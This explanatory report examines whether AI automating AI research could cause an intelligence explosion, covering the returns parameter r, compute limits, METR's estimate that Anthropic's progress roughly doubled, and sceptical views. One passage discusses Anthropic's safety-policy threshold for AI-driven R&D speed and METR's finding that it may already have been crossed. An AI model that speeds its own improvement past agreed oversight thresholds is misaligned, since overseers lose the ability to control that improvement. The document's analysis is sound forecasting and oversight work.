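The value of r can depend heavily on whether research effort includes computing power for experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that software efficiency doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years. Counting only researchers, r is 2. If labour and experimental compute are equally important, research effort is the square root of the product of labour and compute. If this compute doubles every six months, effort doubles 1.25 times a year, the average of 0.5 for labour and 2 for compute, and r is 1/1.25, or 0.8.

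If AI takes over the research and the number of chips stops growing, there are three possible results:

| Assumption | Time for each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|
| Only labour matters | 29% less |
| Compute matters equally, and better software makes experiments cheaper | 19% more |
| Compute matters equally, and experiments cost as much as before | 68% more |

In the last row, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers but not the number of experiments, so research effort grows by only a factor of √2. The same record of progress is consistent with either an explosion or a sharp slowdown, depending on how much experiments contribute to research effort.

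Forethought has several replies. More efficient software reduces the compute that experiments need, because a model that once needed a data centre may later train on a laptop. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A large staff of AI systems working as researchers could design experiments better, catch bugs before the experiments run and stop each one as soon as the answer is clear. They could also concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and better software around the model.

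However, small experiments can miss algorithms that work well only at larger scales. Anyone who tested vision transformers at the scale of LeCun's 1989 network would have rejected them, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as language models got larger. Forethought also concedes that each increase in computing power let researchers look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where there were easy discoveries to make. With a fixed number of chips, those easy discoveries would run out. Taking compute into account, Forethought lowers its range for r to between 0.5 and 2. At the ends of that range, each doubling would take twice as long as the last or 29% less time.

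Training time is a separate obstacle. If every new generation needs a training run of several months, those runs limit how fast research can progress. Forethought argues that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. For example, a thirtyfold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a factor of ten for a larger model. Training time would then delay an explosion more than prevent it, as long as efficiency keeps improving fast enough to allow both shorter runs and larger models. The number of chips will probably keep growing too, which makes rapid progress more likely than these calculations imply.

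### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence of AI speeding up AI research. The most detailed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and conducted about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They measured progress mainly with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and included models that Anthropic had not released. They compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 until then:

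| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the 95% range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. This is an example of the problem that AI scores have no natural unit.

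METR offers two possible reasons why the estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's unreleased models continue the steeper line, so the company's progress can't be explained by one jump with Mythos, its largest family of models, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Public scores alone might fit that explanation. A jump may still have contributed, but when dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was still about 1.6 times as steep as before. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about one and a half times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. If so,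 the pace has been rising, as it would in a feedback loop, but there are too few models, with error bars too large, to establish that.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speedup in Anthropic's progress to help from AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without that help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

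One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now try far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation from the published report.

METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, who credits large-scale reinforcement learning for the fast progress. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025, but the two disagree about why progress has stayed fast since then. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should continue along a straight line, or flatten as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training budget. If AI assistance is the main cause and the assistants keep improving, the line should get steeper. One year of scores is not enough to tell which explanation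 is right.

Outsiders can't check METR's reasons for its subjective estimate of 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR discloses this and says the aim was to avoid helping other developers speed up, which is an understandable commercial reason.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks its findings imply an enormous change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

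1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each contributed half of it before, and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of two to three.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and only labour speeds up, it must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
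3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the necessary speed-up may be about ten times.

A tenfold speed-up here means each researcher gets through ten days of work, including reading, thinking and meetings, in one day. This is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate and would often duplicate one another's work.

In informal polls at Anthropic, staff said on average that its best internal model made them about twelve times faster. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but METR gave the polls little weight because people voted with emoji reactions and little deliberation. Other estimates from 2026 were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees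 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up of all technical work very unlikely. The newer models may be that much more useful, or AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, in which case Cotra's calculation starts from too large a number.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But an acceleration while AI is taking over research is weak evidence of an explosion afterwards. Research speeds up during that period whether r is above or below 1, because total research effort is growing quickly. The value of r makes a visible difference only later, when AI does nearly all the research and the growth in effort has to come from its own improvements.

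The size of the speed-up matters for oversight. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI-driven progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and Cotra believes that Anthropic has already crossed it. In August Anthropic had said in a public document that the speed-up was not yet a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private version of that document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

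### The work that AI does not yet do

The feedback loop would be complete only if AI could do all of the research, but it still needs people for the most important parts. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to those parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it soon might.

The work left to people limits the overall speed-up. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would be at most twice as fast. Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would be at most ten times as fast.

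The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating tasks will lead to explosive progress. Many software companies shipped their products only moderately faster after AI began to write nearly all their code, and it is unclear how much the products improved. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people to keep the work between tasks, such as deciding what to try and whether a result means anything. He also worries that researchers who rely on the same few models will have increasingly similar ideas. In his own group's experiments, AI agents doing open-ended research showed weaknesses in creativity and judgment, though he accepts that developers may soon overcome these.

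In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam argued that recursive self-improvement would not bring a fast takeoff in the near future. His comparison of benchmark scores with work inside AI companies supports some caution. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), he extended the argument to large numbers of agents working in parallel and doubted that they would make AI dramatically more capable.

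In Jones's formula, this depends on λ, the exponent that describes how much extra effort helps at any one time. Erdil and colleagues cite an analysis of many earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, because people can't easily divide research into parts and work on them simultaneously. If the same holds for AI agents and λ is 0.5, running a hundred times as many of them would make research only ten times as fast. For a given β, r would also be half what it would be if λ were 1.
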